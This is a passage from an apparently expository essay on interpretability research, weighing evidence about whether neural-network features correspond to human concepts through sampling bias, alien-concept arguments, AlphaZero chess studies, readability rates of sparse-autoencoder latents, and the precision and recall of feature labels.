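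Now suppose someone draws one feature at random and it turns out to be nameable. The probability of this was 0.8 if concepts are shared and 0.2 if they aren't, so the result favours sharing by 4 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the thirty chosen features provided. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give sharing a probability of 80 percent.

A generous labeller takes most of this away. Let p be the share of features that are nameable, and let q be the share of the unnameable ones that still get a label good enough to pass the test. The share of all features with a passing label is then

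p + q(1 − p)

If q is 0.7, this comes to 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.94 if concepts are shared, and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 if they aren't. A randomly drawn feature with a passing label therefore favours sharing by only about 1.24 to 1. We would need seven such features to outweigh one whose label we could trust.

A feature without a passing label is still as strong evidence against shared concepts as it would be with a perfect labeller. The probability of such a feature is 0.06 if concepts are shared and 0.24 if they aren't, a ratio of 4 to 1 against sharing. Unlabelled features are therefore much more informative than labelled ones, but papers that show only their clearest cases leave them out.

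Researchers also have to know how often their labeller gives passing labels to things without meaning. Suppose they label a large random sample of features and 78 percent pass. If concepts aren't shared and q is 0.7, we should expect 76 percent. If concepts are shared and the labeller never names an unnameable feature, we should expect 80 percent. The result is equally close to both, so researchers can't use it to decide between them until they measure how often the labeller makes this mistake.

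The 20 percent figure also helps the optimists' case, because it fits only the strong alien view. Against a milder view that predicts 70 percent, even a random draw with a perfect labeller favours sharing by only 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.14 to 1.

### What random sampling and blind scoring can repair

Optimists can reply that choosing which features to report doesn't create them. However many latents Anthropic's researchers passed over, one they kept was active on a Greek sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and on photographs of it. Ronge and colleagues confirmed the general point on a different model, Llama. Their coffee latent was active on German and Japanese translations of a passage about coffee, and its activity rose as test sentences came closer to the topic. When they artificially raised the latent's activity, Llama continued the words "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of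 a margarita.

Cases like these show that some features resemble human concepts, but hand-picked examples can't support a claim about most features.

Researchers can draw latents at random and report all of them, so that they cannot search for good cases and show only those. *Toward Transparent AI* recommends testing methods on random or deliberately difficult cases, and stating plainly when a method succeeds only on some of them.

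Fixing the rule for drawing latents in advance is safest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. It concludes that even a checker with a lot of access can be unable to distinguish cherry-picking from ordinary variation. An outsider may be able to rerun the stated procedure and get the same result, but someone could still have considered alternatives and dropped them. The same reasoning seems to apply to a list of thirty latents.

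Blind scoring addresses a different part of the bias. Scorers who don't know which passages activated a latent are less likely to let their expectations influence the score. The research group EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that sorts text into what should activate the latent and what shouldn't. A good label has high recall, meaning that it covers most of the text that activates the latent, and high precision, meaning that it covers little else. The climate change label would have low recall, because nearly all the text that activates its latent is about something else. But the scorers have to see weakly activating passages as well as strongly activating ones, or the test will repeat the bias towards the top examples.

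In the BERT experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random and kept the annotators blind, but the annotators still found patterns that disappeared in other collections of text. Each set contained only the top ten sentences from a single source, which neither precaution could correct for.

Random sampling also can't undo the selection during extraction. A random draw from an autoencoder's latents is a fair sample of those latents, but it won't include a model's stranger features if the autoencoder missed them. Scoring labels has a similar limit, because a failed label may belong to a latent that means nothing or to one whose meaning nobody has a word for.

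## The case that models hold concepts people have no words for

A third position, unlike the sceptics' argument about the evidence, is a claim about the models themselves: they have learned concepts that people have no words for. If so, even perfect labellers given an unbiased sample of features would find many that nobody could name. Yudkowsky's 2022 statement about the inside of GPT-3 is an extreme version of this view. Milder versions hold that networks have features for bridges and coffee alongside others that are foreign to us.

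Many latents have no good label, but this doesn't show that models hold concepts people have no words for. The labeller may have missed a good label, or the latent may mean nothing. Defenders of the position need to show that a network uses a latent to represent a real pattern that people have no word for.

### Three meanings of "not shared"

Some concepts do not have names yet. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which means a sense of warmth and cosiness, often in company. English has no single word for it, but an English speaker understands it after one sentence of explanation.

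Other concepts can't be conveyed in a sentence, but people who lack them can learn them through examples and practice. Somebody who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would form one soon after arriving somewhere snowy, whereas a student of quantum mechanics needs years to learn its concepts.

A concept could also be impossible for people to learn to use, however much they were taught. For example, it might depend on more quantities than a human brain can keep track of at once.

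Concepts that people merely have no name for are little evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, since people could adopt them as soon as someone pointed them out. Concepts that people would have to learn are mostly compatible with it too, because a network may have been trained on patterns that people haven't seen. Concepts beyond human grasp would contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, and would mean that people can't fully check what a model is doing by reading its features.

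Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation of a network depends on who wants it, and particularly on the concepts that person already has. People can learn new concepts, which may let them explain features that nobody can explain today. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans, using concepts they have or could learn, can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise, meaning networks that have learned regularities which also hold for new data.

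If the principle is true, a model may have many concepts that people have no names for but could learn, but the algorithms it uses to generalise won't depend on concepts that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explaining networks by their internal mechanisms can't succeed unless the principle is true. Their argument gives researchers a reason to hope that the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for the principle.

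### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some concepts that only machines have. Their main example comes from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised people who knew how top players usually play, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

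Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and models seem to share will differ when examined closely. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. People who call it "sentiment" will tend to assume it tracks what they mean by the word. A new word would make it easier to remember that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet discovered. Using new words is good advice for anyone who labels latents, and it partly answers the sceptics' complaint about generous labelling. But Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, so their argument isn't evidence that they do.

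The argument is also milder than the title of their paper. They discuss the objection that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. They largely concede this but reply that long descriptions are awkward to use, which is a reason to name concepts that people can already describe. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe a house every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

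Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen again as machines surpass people. This is their reply to another objection, that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They grant that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance. They also expect adversarial examples to persist, where a tiny change to the input, such as one meaningless word in a prompt, drastically changes the output for reasons nobody can follow.

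To show that new words can work, they added some to Gemma. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers trained only the embedding of the new word, E_w, and left the rest of the model unchanged:

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a response the word should lead to, and y_r is a response it should not lead to. The loss L falls as the model favours y_c over y_r more strongly. The new word ends up meaning whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the others.

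The first new word was for response length. It replaced "ensure" in prompts such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words". Gemma never met the length requirement on the test instructions when they used "ensure", but did so much more often when they used the new word.

The second new word was for variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would hit the right number within 10 attempts 69 percent of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts gave it only about a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly. The word made its guesses much more varied.

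Unlike these two words, which carry a human concept into the model, the third takes its concept from the model. Gemma wrote and scored several responses to each instruction, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word, it refused on safety grounds. Across 50 responses of each kind, Gemma's own scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

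The word does combine with "extremely" and "not", although the training didn't include negation. But the standards the experiment revealed are easy to describe in plain English. Gemma scores rich language highly and refusals badly. To show that the word has a meaning English lacks, researchers would have to find an effect that no ordinary description, such as "extremely good", can produce. So this result supports at most the claim that some machine concepts don't have names yet.

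With some saliency-map methods, people could not distinguish the results for a trained network from those for an untrained one, either by eye or with standard measurements. Researchers usually conclude that these methods don't work. Hewitt and colleagues suggest instead that people and their measurements may be unable to capture the machine's concepts. That is possible, but if every failure to find meaning can count as evidence of concepts foreign to people, this position is as hard to refute as the natural abstraction hypothesis is when its defenders excuse every mismatch.

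Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that sparse autoencoders, which need no list of concepts, are good for discovering unknown ones. They cite a study of news headlines and speeches in the US Congress, in which an autoencoder's latents received labels such as "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". These concepts are unknown only in the sense that nobody had listed them beforehand. Peng and colleagues identify a concept by its description in ordinary language, so their method would miss any concept that has no such description.

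### The valley of confused abstractions

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), published a graph that predicts when models will have concepts foreign to people. He published it after long discussions with Olah, who used it to explain how he expected interpretability to change as models grow stronger. Interpretability starts high, drops into what Olah called a valley of confused abstractions, climbs to a peak near human-level performance, and then falls again.

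The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Anyone can read the coefficients, so few people dispute this part of it.

In the valley, models are too weak to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that only roughly match them. Two findings seem to support this, but both have other possible explanations. The first is that some neurons are polysemantic, like the one that responds to both cats and cars. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network with such neurons may still have distinct features, which look muddled only when neurons are studied one at a time. The second is that image classifiers rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. This may come from training on still photographs, or from a network design that is good at spotting repeated patterns.

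As evidence for the climb out of the valley, evhub's post cites Olah's observation that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, didn't think this was strong evidence. He wrote that the concepts in better classifiers seem close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that when researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. The comparison is also between two image classifiers, so it tells us little about language models.

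In 2019, no evidence supported the curve's final descent. Olah hypothesized that concepts in models beyond human level would still be crisp but increasingly alien. In the comments, someone asked him where AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, belonged on the curve. He answered that without examining it he could offer only "wild speculation". He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped people could understand them with effort. He had already learned a lot about how dog breeds differ by studying ordinary image classifiers.

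He imagined a gradual descent in which concepts take more and more work to master but remain very useful to anyone who masters them. Most concepts along the descent would therefore be learnable. evhub suspected that the descent might not happen at all for someone with AI systems to help with the reading.

An unreadable feature is hard to use as evidence because it could belong to either the valley or the final descent of the curve. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), for example, Ilyas and colleagues altered a set of training images so that only patterns that mean nothing to people could predict the right answer. Classifiers trained on these images still did well on a test set, and the altered images also worked for networks with different designs. The patterns are therefore real regularities in the images, and networks use them.

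This is better evidence for the third position than any unlabelled latent, because it identifies patterns that networks use and people don't see. We would have to compare classifiers of increasing strength to find out whether these patterns are good concepts that people happen to lack. If they are, stronger classifiers should keep them, whereas if these classifiers are in the valley, stronger ones should come to rely on patterns that people recognise.

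### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test. Players have recorded their ideas about it for centuries, so researchers have a fair estimate of what people know, and programs have long played better than any human. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations. Those concepts were chosen in advance, but the paper also used a method that needs no such list and found several more patterns that people could interpret. These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis more strongly than similar results from language models, which learn from human writing.

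Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. They began with chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The concepts that explain these differences are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

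AlphaZero examines many possible continuations of a position before it moves. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it rated best and several worse ones. They then searched for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, along which the activations were at least as high throughout the better continuation:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the better continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. For example, if AlphaZero's plan is to make its pieces more active, a direction for piece activity should meet this condition. For plans to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

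This produced many candidates, including known concepts and directions that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them first for teachability. For each candidate, they gathered other positions that met the same condition and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of them. This requirement eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the rest, they trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

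The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and summarised each set of activations by its k main directions. They then tried to rebuild v from each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a candidate only if the result was positive for every k they tried, which eliminated another 27.1 percent. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

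A positive score means that activations from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than activations from human games do, but the concept may still appear in human play. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, not what they think about those positions. A concept could get a positive score even if grandmasters understand it, because they might rarely get the chance to use it.

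The researchers then tested 13 of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before and after a period of study. In that period they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the first puzzles, with no names or explanations. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
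|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If study had made no difference, we would expect about as many declines as improvements, so this suggests that they learned something, though it is less clear what. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the exercise may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no untaught group to compare them with.

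In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provokes Black into a weakening pawn move, and then back to e3. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but it was unfamiliar to use it in this position and combine it with a later queen sacrifice. One player called this concept "useful" but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people bring fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a given position, while AlphaZero has developed its own.

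The AlphaZero study also describes the concepts in ordinary chess terms, but warns that the descriptions oversimplify. It describes one concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would hardly help anyone find the right move. The players learned from examples instead, so the study mainly supports the view that AlphaZero has concepts people can learn with effort.

Schut and colleagues tested only concepts that had passed the teachability filter, so the eight improvements don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. An unknown number of the discarded 97.6 percent were familiar ideas or meaningless directions, so they can't all be counted as alien.

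The filter also tested whether another version of AlphaZero could learn each concept, so a concept could pass and still be beyond any human. The five concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve are candidates, but the sample is far too small to tell. If studying raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25 to 47 percent for every concept, then with four puzzles before and four after, about 38 percent of concepts would still show no gain by chance. That is about five out of 13, the number observed. To distinguish a hard concept from one that humans can't learn, researchers would need many more puzzles and much longer study. Even then, a player who failed might have succeeded with a better teacher.

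## How many features are readable in a random sample

In published samples, the share of units counted as readable ranges from less than 1 percent to about 86 percent. Some of this spread reflects real differences between the samples, which come from different networks and consist of neurons in some cases and latents in others. But much of it comes from decisions about which units to count and how high to set the threshold for readability.

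### Samples from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's 2023 project avoided selection by labelling every neuron in GPT-2. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300, received a label that scored at least 0.8 on simulation. The average score was 0.15, according to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026). OpenAI computed its scores on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a unit is inactive on most text, such a mixture mainly tests whether a label can distinguish strong activity from none. Most of GPT-2's neurons still scored poorly, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

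Latents did somewhat better. Cunningham and colleagues published labels for the first five latents in their autoencoder, whose order is arbitrary, so these were not hand-picked. The five scores average 0.31. The highest, 0.57, was for a label that described activity on the number 5 and weaker activity on personal names and some nouns, which is hardly a single concept. In a larger comparison, with 150 units per method, latents in the early layers scored far better than random directions or single entries of the activation, but those in the last layer scored hardly any better. A sample from one layer therefore can't represent a whole model.

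Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automated score. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a one-layer language model, and one of them rated latents and neurons in a blind test. To avoid relying on the top examples, they divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and rated each interval against an overall explanation of the unit. The work was slow, and the sample was 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

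A unit counted as quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for latents' intervals was 12, so at least half of them were well above the threshold. But each interval is only part of a latent, and the explanations fitted the strongly active intervals better than the weak ones.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, wrote a label for each and scored the label by simulation. It also rated how well the activating text matched the label, on a scale from 0 to 3. Latents did significantly better on both measures. The researchers also inspected 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They charted the scores without setting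 a threshold for readability, so the experiment shows that latents are more readable than neurons but not what share of latents are readable.

### The pass mark and the judge

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder test themselves on 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, usually with 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The share of latents that counts as readable depends on the cutoff, since about six in seven scored at least 30 percent but only a third scored over 80 percent.

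How many latents look readable also depends on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the same latents much as the human did, with a correlation of 0.85, but mostly gave them lower scores. Llama 3.1 8b, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, so most of the sample would have looked unreadable if it had been the only judge.

### The Boltz-1 sample

The newest of these samples comes from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Jedryszek and Crook used an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on one of its middle layers. They ranked the latents by how often they are active and sampled 150 from between the 20th and 60th percentiles. They then removed nine that were active too widely or in too few proteins, which left 141.

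For each remaining latent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 24 to 54 intruder trials. The trials used stretches of 33 amino acids, some of them highlighted, in place of text. The judge also saw the proteins' names and some nearby annotations from a biological database.

The judge did significantly better than chance on 61 latents, meaning that guessing would do as well less than 5 percent of the time. This is a lenient test, because at the median of 42 trials, the judge needs only 14 correct answers and can be wrong two times out of three. Up to about seven of the 61 results could also be due to luck. Jedryszek and Crook therefore counted a latent as interpretable only if the judge found the intruder in at least half of the trials, which was true of 17 latents.

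| Sample | Judge | Pass mark | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | About 0.3 percent |
| 56 latents of SmolLM2 135M | Human | Intruder accuracy of at least 30 percent | About 86 percent |
| The same 56 latents | Human | Intruder accuracy above 80 percent | About 33 percent |
| 141 latents of Boltz-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Intruder accuracy above chance | 43 percent |
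| The same 141 latents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Intruder accuracy of at least 50 percent | 12 percent |

The 12 percent applies only to latents in one frequency band, which Jedryszek and Crook chose after an earlier design failed. They were testing whether latents that reappear in separately trained autoencoders are easier to read. Their first comparison used latents that are active often, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable. The share would probably have been lower than 12 percent across the full range of frequencies. In a separate check, four of 13 random latents (31 percent) scored above chance, compared with 43 percent in the chosen band, but 13 latents are too few to establish a difference.

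In a pilot, every latent scored close to chance, so the researchers checked the judge on 20 latents that they knew responded to a single amino acid. The judge found the intruder only 17 percent of the time. The researchers had limited its answers to 16 tokens, and when they raised the limit to 512, it scored 97 percent on the same latents. Without this check, the low scores would have looked like evidence that the latents were unreadable.

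Even the repaired judge mostly detected one kind of pattern, a consistent response to a particular amino acid. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder in 36.3 percent of all trials, slightly more than the judge's 34.3 percent. Of the 111 latents that did not mainly respond to one amino acid, only one passed. The 12 percent is therefore close to the share of latents with that one pattern. The sample may also contain latents for a shape or function that involves several amino acids, but this judge would usually have failed them.

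SmolLM2's latents look far more readable than Boltz-1's, but we can't attribute the difference to the models, because the studies also used different judges and sampled latents differently. None of these samples come from a leading language model of 2026, and the share of readable latents in such a model could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

### Dead, rare and split latents

Some latents are never active in the text that researchers use to test them. Researchers usually leave out these "dead" latents when they calculate the share of latents that are readable, which changes the result a great deal for a large autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was not active anywhere in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2 percent of latents were dead in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35 percent in the one with 4 million, and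 65 percent in the one with 34 million, leaving the largest with about 12 million live latents.

Suppose that 70 percent of the live latents are readable in both the smallest and the largest autoencoders. If we count dead latents as unreadable, the share of readable latents is about 69 percent in the smallest and 25 percent in the largest. The largest would seem much less readable, even though its live latents are just as readable.

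Leaving out dead latents is reasonable when the question is what the language model represents. A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it reflects the autoencoder's training rather than the model. But a latent for something very rare can look dead. A latent that is active on one token in 10 million on average has about a 37 percent chance of being inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

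Bricken and colleagues left out 11 percent of their autoencoder's latents, of which 168 were not active on any of 100 million examples and 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. The 292 had other unusual properties, which suggests they were faulty, but a rule that drops all rare latents could also remove the most specialised concepts. Removing very frequent latents, as Jedryszek and Crook's screen did, more clearly raises the share of readable latents, since very frequent latents are often hard to read. They are also active in much of what the model does.

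The size of the autoencoder also affects the count, because a larger one can split a concept into several latents, and a count of latents then includes that concept several times. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. In one of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

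The readable share of an autoencoder's latents depends partly on how the autoencoder splits them, so it isn't a share of the model's concepts. For example, an autoencoder might have ten latents, five of them readable. A larger autoencoder for the same model might split each readable latent into eleven readable ones and leave the other five as they were. The readable share would then rise from 50 percent to 92 percent (55 of 60). If unreadable latents split more than readable ones, the share would fall.

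### Counting by activity

Instead of giving every latent one vote, we can weight each by how much it is active. Let fⱼ be the fraction of tokens on which latent j is active, and aⱼ its average strength when it is. The readable share of total activation is then

Σ fⱼaⱼ over readable latents / Σ fⱼaⱼ over all latents

Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 live latents, 700 of them readable. Each readable latent is active on 100 of every million tokens, with an average strength of 2, and each unreadable latent is active on 1,000, with an average strength of 1.

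| What is counted, per million tokens | Readable latents | Unreadable latents | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 700 | 300 | 70 percent |
| Occasions on which a latent is active | 70,000 | 300,000 | 19 percent |
| Total activation | 140,000 | 300,000 | 32 percent |

A paper about this autoencoder could truthfully report that 70 percent of its latents are readable, even though readers would understand only a minority of the activity on a typical passage. The example assumes that unreadable latents are active more often than readable ones. The frequent latents in Boltz-1 suggest that this can happen. Dead latents don't affect the last two rows because they are never active.

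The last two rows still overestimate how much we understand, because they count all of a readable latent's activity as understood. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that the latent responds more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. In the made-up autoencoder, if only half of the readable latents' total activation fits their labels, the share we understand falls from 32 to 16 percent.

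Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about weak activations, because they argued that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also reported that setting very weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This is a good reason to weight by strength as well as by how often a latent is active. Weighting by strength doesn't help with latents that are unreadable even when they are strongly active.

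Counting each latent once is a reasonable way to judge whether a model has many concepts in common with people, if the count allows for splitting. But understanding what the model is doing on a given page requires weighting latents by how often they are active, because a latent about Alcatraz helps little if it is active once in a million words.

### Whether readable units matter more

A unit can be very active and still have little effect on the output. If the readable units account for most of the effect on the output, we might understand a network well even when only a small share of its units are readable. The classic test is to delete units and see how much worse the network performs.

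Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how far each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. People find such units easy to name. But selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost when the researchers deleted a unit. Deleting a unit that didn't clearly respond to one class more than the others could reduce accuracy just as much.

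Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed this for overall accuracy in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but they also measured accuracy on each class. Deleting a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy, yet it could seriously damage accuracy on particular classes, and the unit's selectivity helped to predict this damage. In a test with a thousand classes, losing one class barely changes the average, which is probably part of why selective units had seemed unimportant.

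Deleting a unit shows whether a trained network relies on it, but a network trained differently might not need such units. In another 2020 paper, *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. One network did as well with its selectivity reduced to less than half, and another improved with lower selectivity. Raising selectivity made the networks less accurate. At least in these classifiers, good performance did not require units that people can easily match to a class.

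Readable features in general could still be important despite these results. A curve detector is readable, but it has low selectivity because many classes of object contain curves. The experiments also concern neurons, and a concept spread over many neurons can remain after the loss of any one of them.

Latents allow a closer test, but most examples so far were chosen rather than sampled at random. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about John, who says he wants to be alone, and ranked the active latents by how much each pushed the model towards "sad" and away from "happy". The top two were readable, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. To find out whether this is typical, researchers would have to delete randomly chosen readable and unreadable latents on ordinary text and compare the effects for latents that are similarly active.

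### What an unreadable latent may be

Some of the unreadable features in a sample come from the autoencoder. An autoencoder with too few latents may merge several features into one that makes little sense. Bricken and colleagues found latents that responded to every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the beginning of a word, and at first took them for bugs because they seemed to serve no purpose in the model. In autoencoders with more latents, the "P" latent split into many that responded to "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the model's predictions.

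In other cases the latent is sound, but the label or the judge is wrong. One Boltz-1 latent scored 42 percent on the intruder test, so it counts as unreadable in the table above. It was described as responding where a protein binds zinc. Zinc usually binds to two amino acids, and among these the latent was active at known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected by chance. Most latents below the pass mark have not been checked in this way, so nobody knows how many of them are also sound.

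A latent may also represent something real that people have no ready name for. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the researchers saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. Its other top examples also decoded to ordinary text, while those of the other two latents did not, so the third latent responds to base64 that encodes readable text.

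No common word describes this, and a labeller who saw only the raw strings would probably have given up or written "base64". But a programmer can understand it from a one-sentence explanation, so it is a concept humans can grasp.

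## Whether labels match what the features respond to

A label usually comes from a few passages that activate a unit, so it can look right and still misdescribe most of what the unit does. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI found a neuron in GPT-2 that appeared to respond to the word "stop", but most of the other instances of "stop" they checked did not activate it. The neuron actually responded to "don't stop" and "won't stop", so the correct label was nearly as simple as the wrong one.

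### Precision and recall

A latent can be active where its label does not apply, or inactive where the label does apply. Precision measures how well it avoids the first fault, and recall how well it avoids the second:

precision = activating words that fit the label / all activating words

recall = activating words that fit the label / all words that fit the label

With the label "stop", Gao's neuron had low recall. The F1 score combines the two measures and is low if either of them is:

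F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent labeled "diseases" is active on 1,000 words in a large body of text, and 600 of these are disease words. The text contains 5,000 disease words in total. The latent's precision is 600/1,000 = 0.6, its recall is 600/5,000 = 0.12, and its F1 is 0.2. Yet the twenty words that activate it most strongly could all be disease words, so anyone who looked only at those would see no exceptions to the label. Because the latent is inactive on 88 percent of the disease words, we could hardly claim that it represents the concept of disease.

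Some researchers, including EleutherAI, treat the label as a prediction of the latent's activity. For the dispute about shared concepts, it is more natural to treat the latent as a detector of whatever the label names. Switching between these approaches swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. When the latent is the detector, recall measures how well it meets Freiesleben's coactivation condition, which requires part of a network to be active when the concept is present.

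### Why ordinary scores miss low recall

Detection scoring seldom exposes low recall, because researchers usually draw the inactive passages at random.

Suppose the text in the example has 10 million words, cut into about 312,500 passages of 32 words. The latent is inactive on 4,400 words that fit its label, and these words appear in at most 1.4 percent of the passages. In a test with twenty active and twenty inactive passages, there is about a 75 percent chance that none of the inactive passages contains such a word. A judge who applied the label perfectly would be right on about twelve of the active passages and nearly all the inactive ones, for an expected accuracy of 79 percent. If the latent were active on every word that fits its label, its recall would be 1 instead of 0.12, but the expected accuracy would be 80 percent.

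Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the same weakness in OpenAI's simulation scores, which relied on five strongly activating passages and five random ones. They imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share p of passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

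1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance is about 0.5 percent. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron never responds to one of the two years the label names.

To expose low recall, researchers have to collect things that fit the label on purpose and check whether the unit responds to them.

### Early tests on neurons

A label's precision also depends on the text. The BERT neuron's top sentences from Quora were about songs, but those from Wikipedia and novels were not. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations of every neuron across all pairs of text collections and found that the ranges overlapped in 38 percent of cases, so in those cases neither collection's top sentences all activated the neuron more strongly than the other's.

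Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether a word became steadily more or less common in sentences as a neuron's activation increased. It did for 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in sentences from novels and for 22.7 percent in one of the two Wikipedia collections. Only 7.4 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in both collections, compared with the roughly 6 percent expected if the two were unrelated. A few directions kept a meaning across collections, but a label taken from one collection was unreliable in another.

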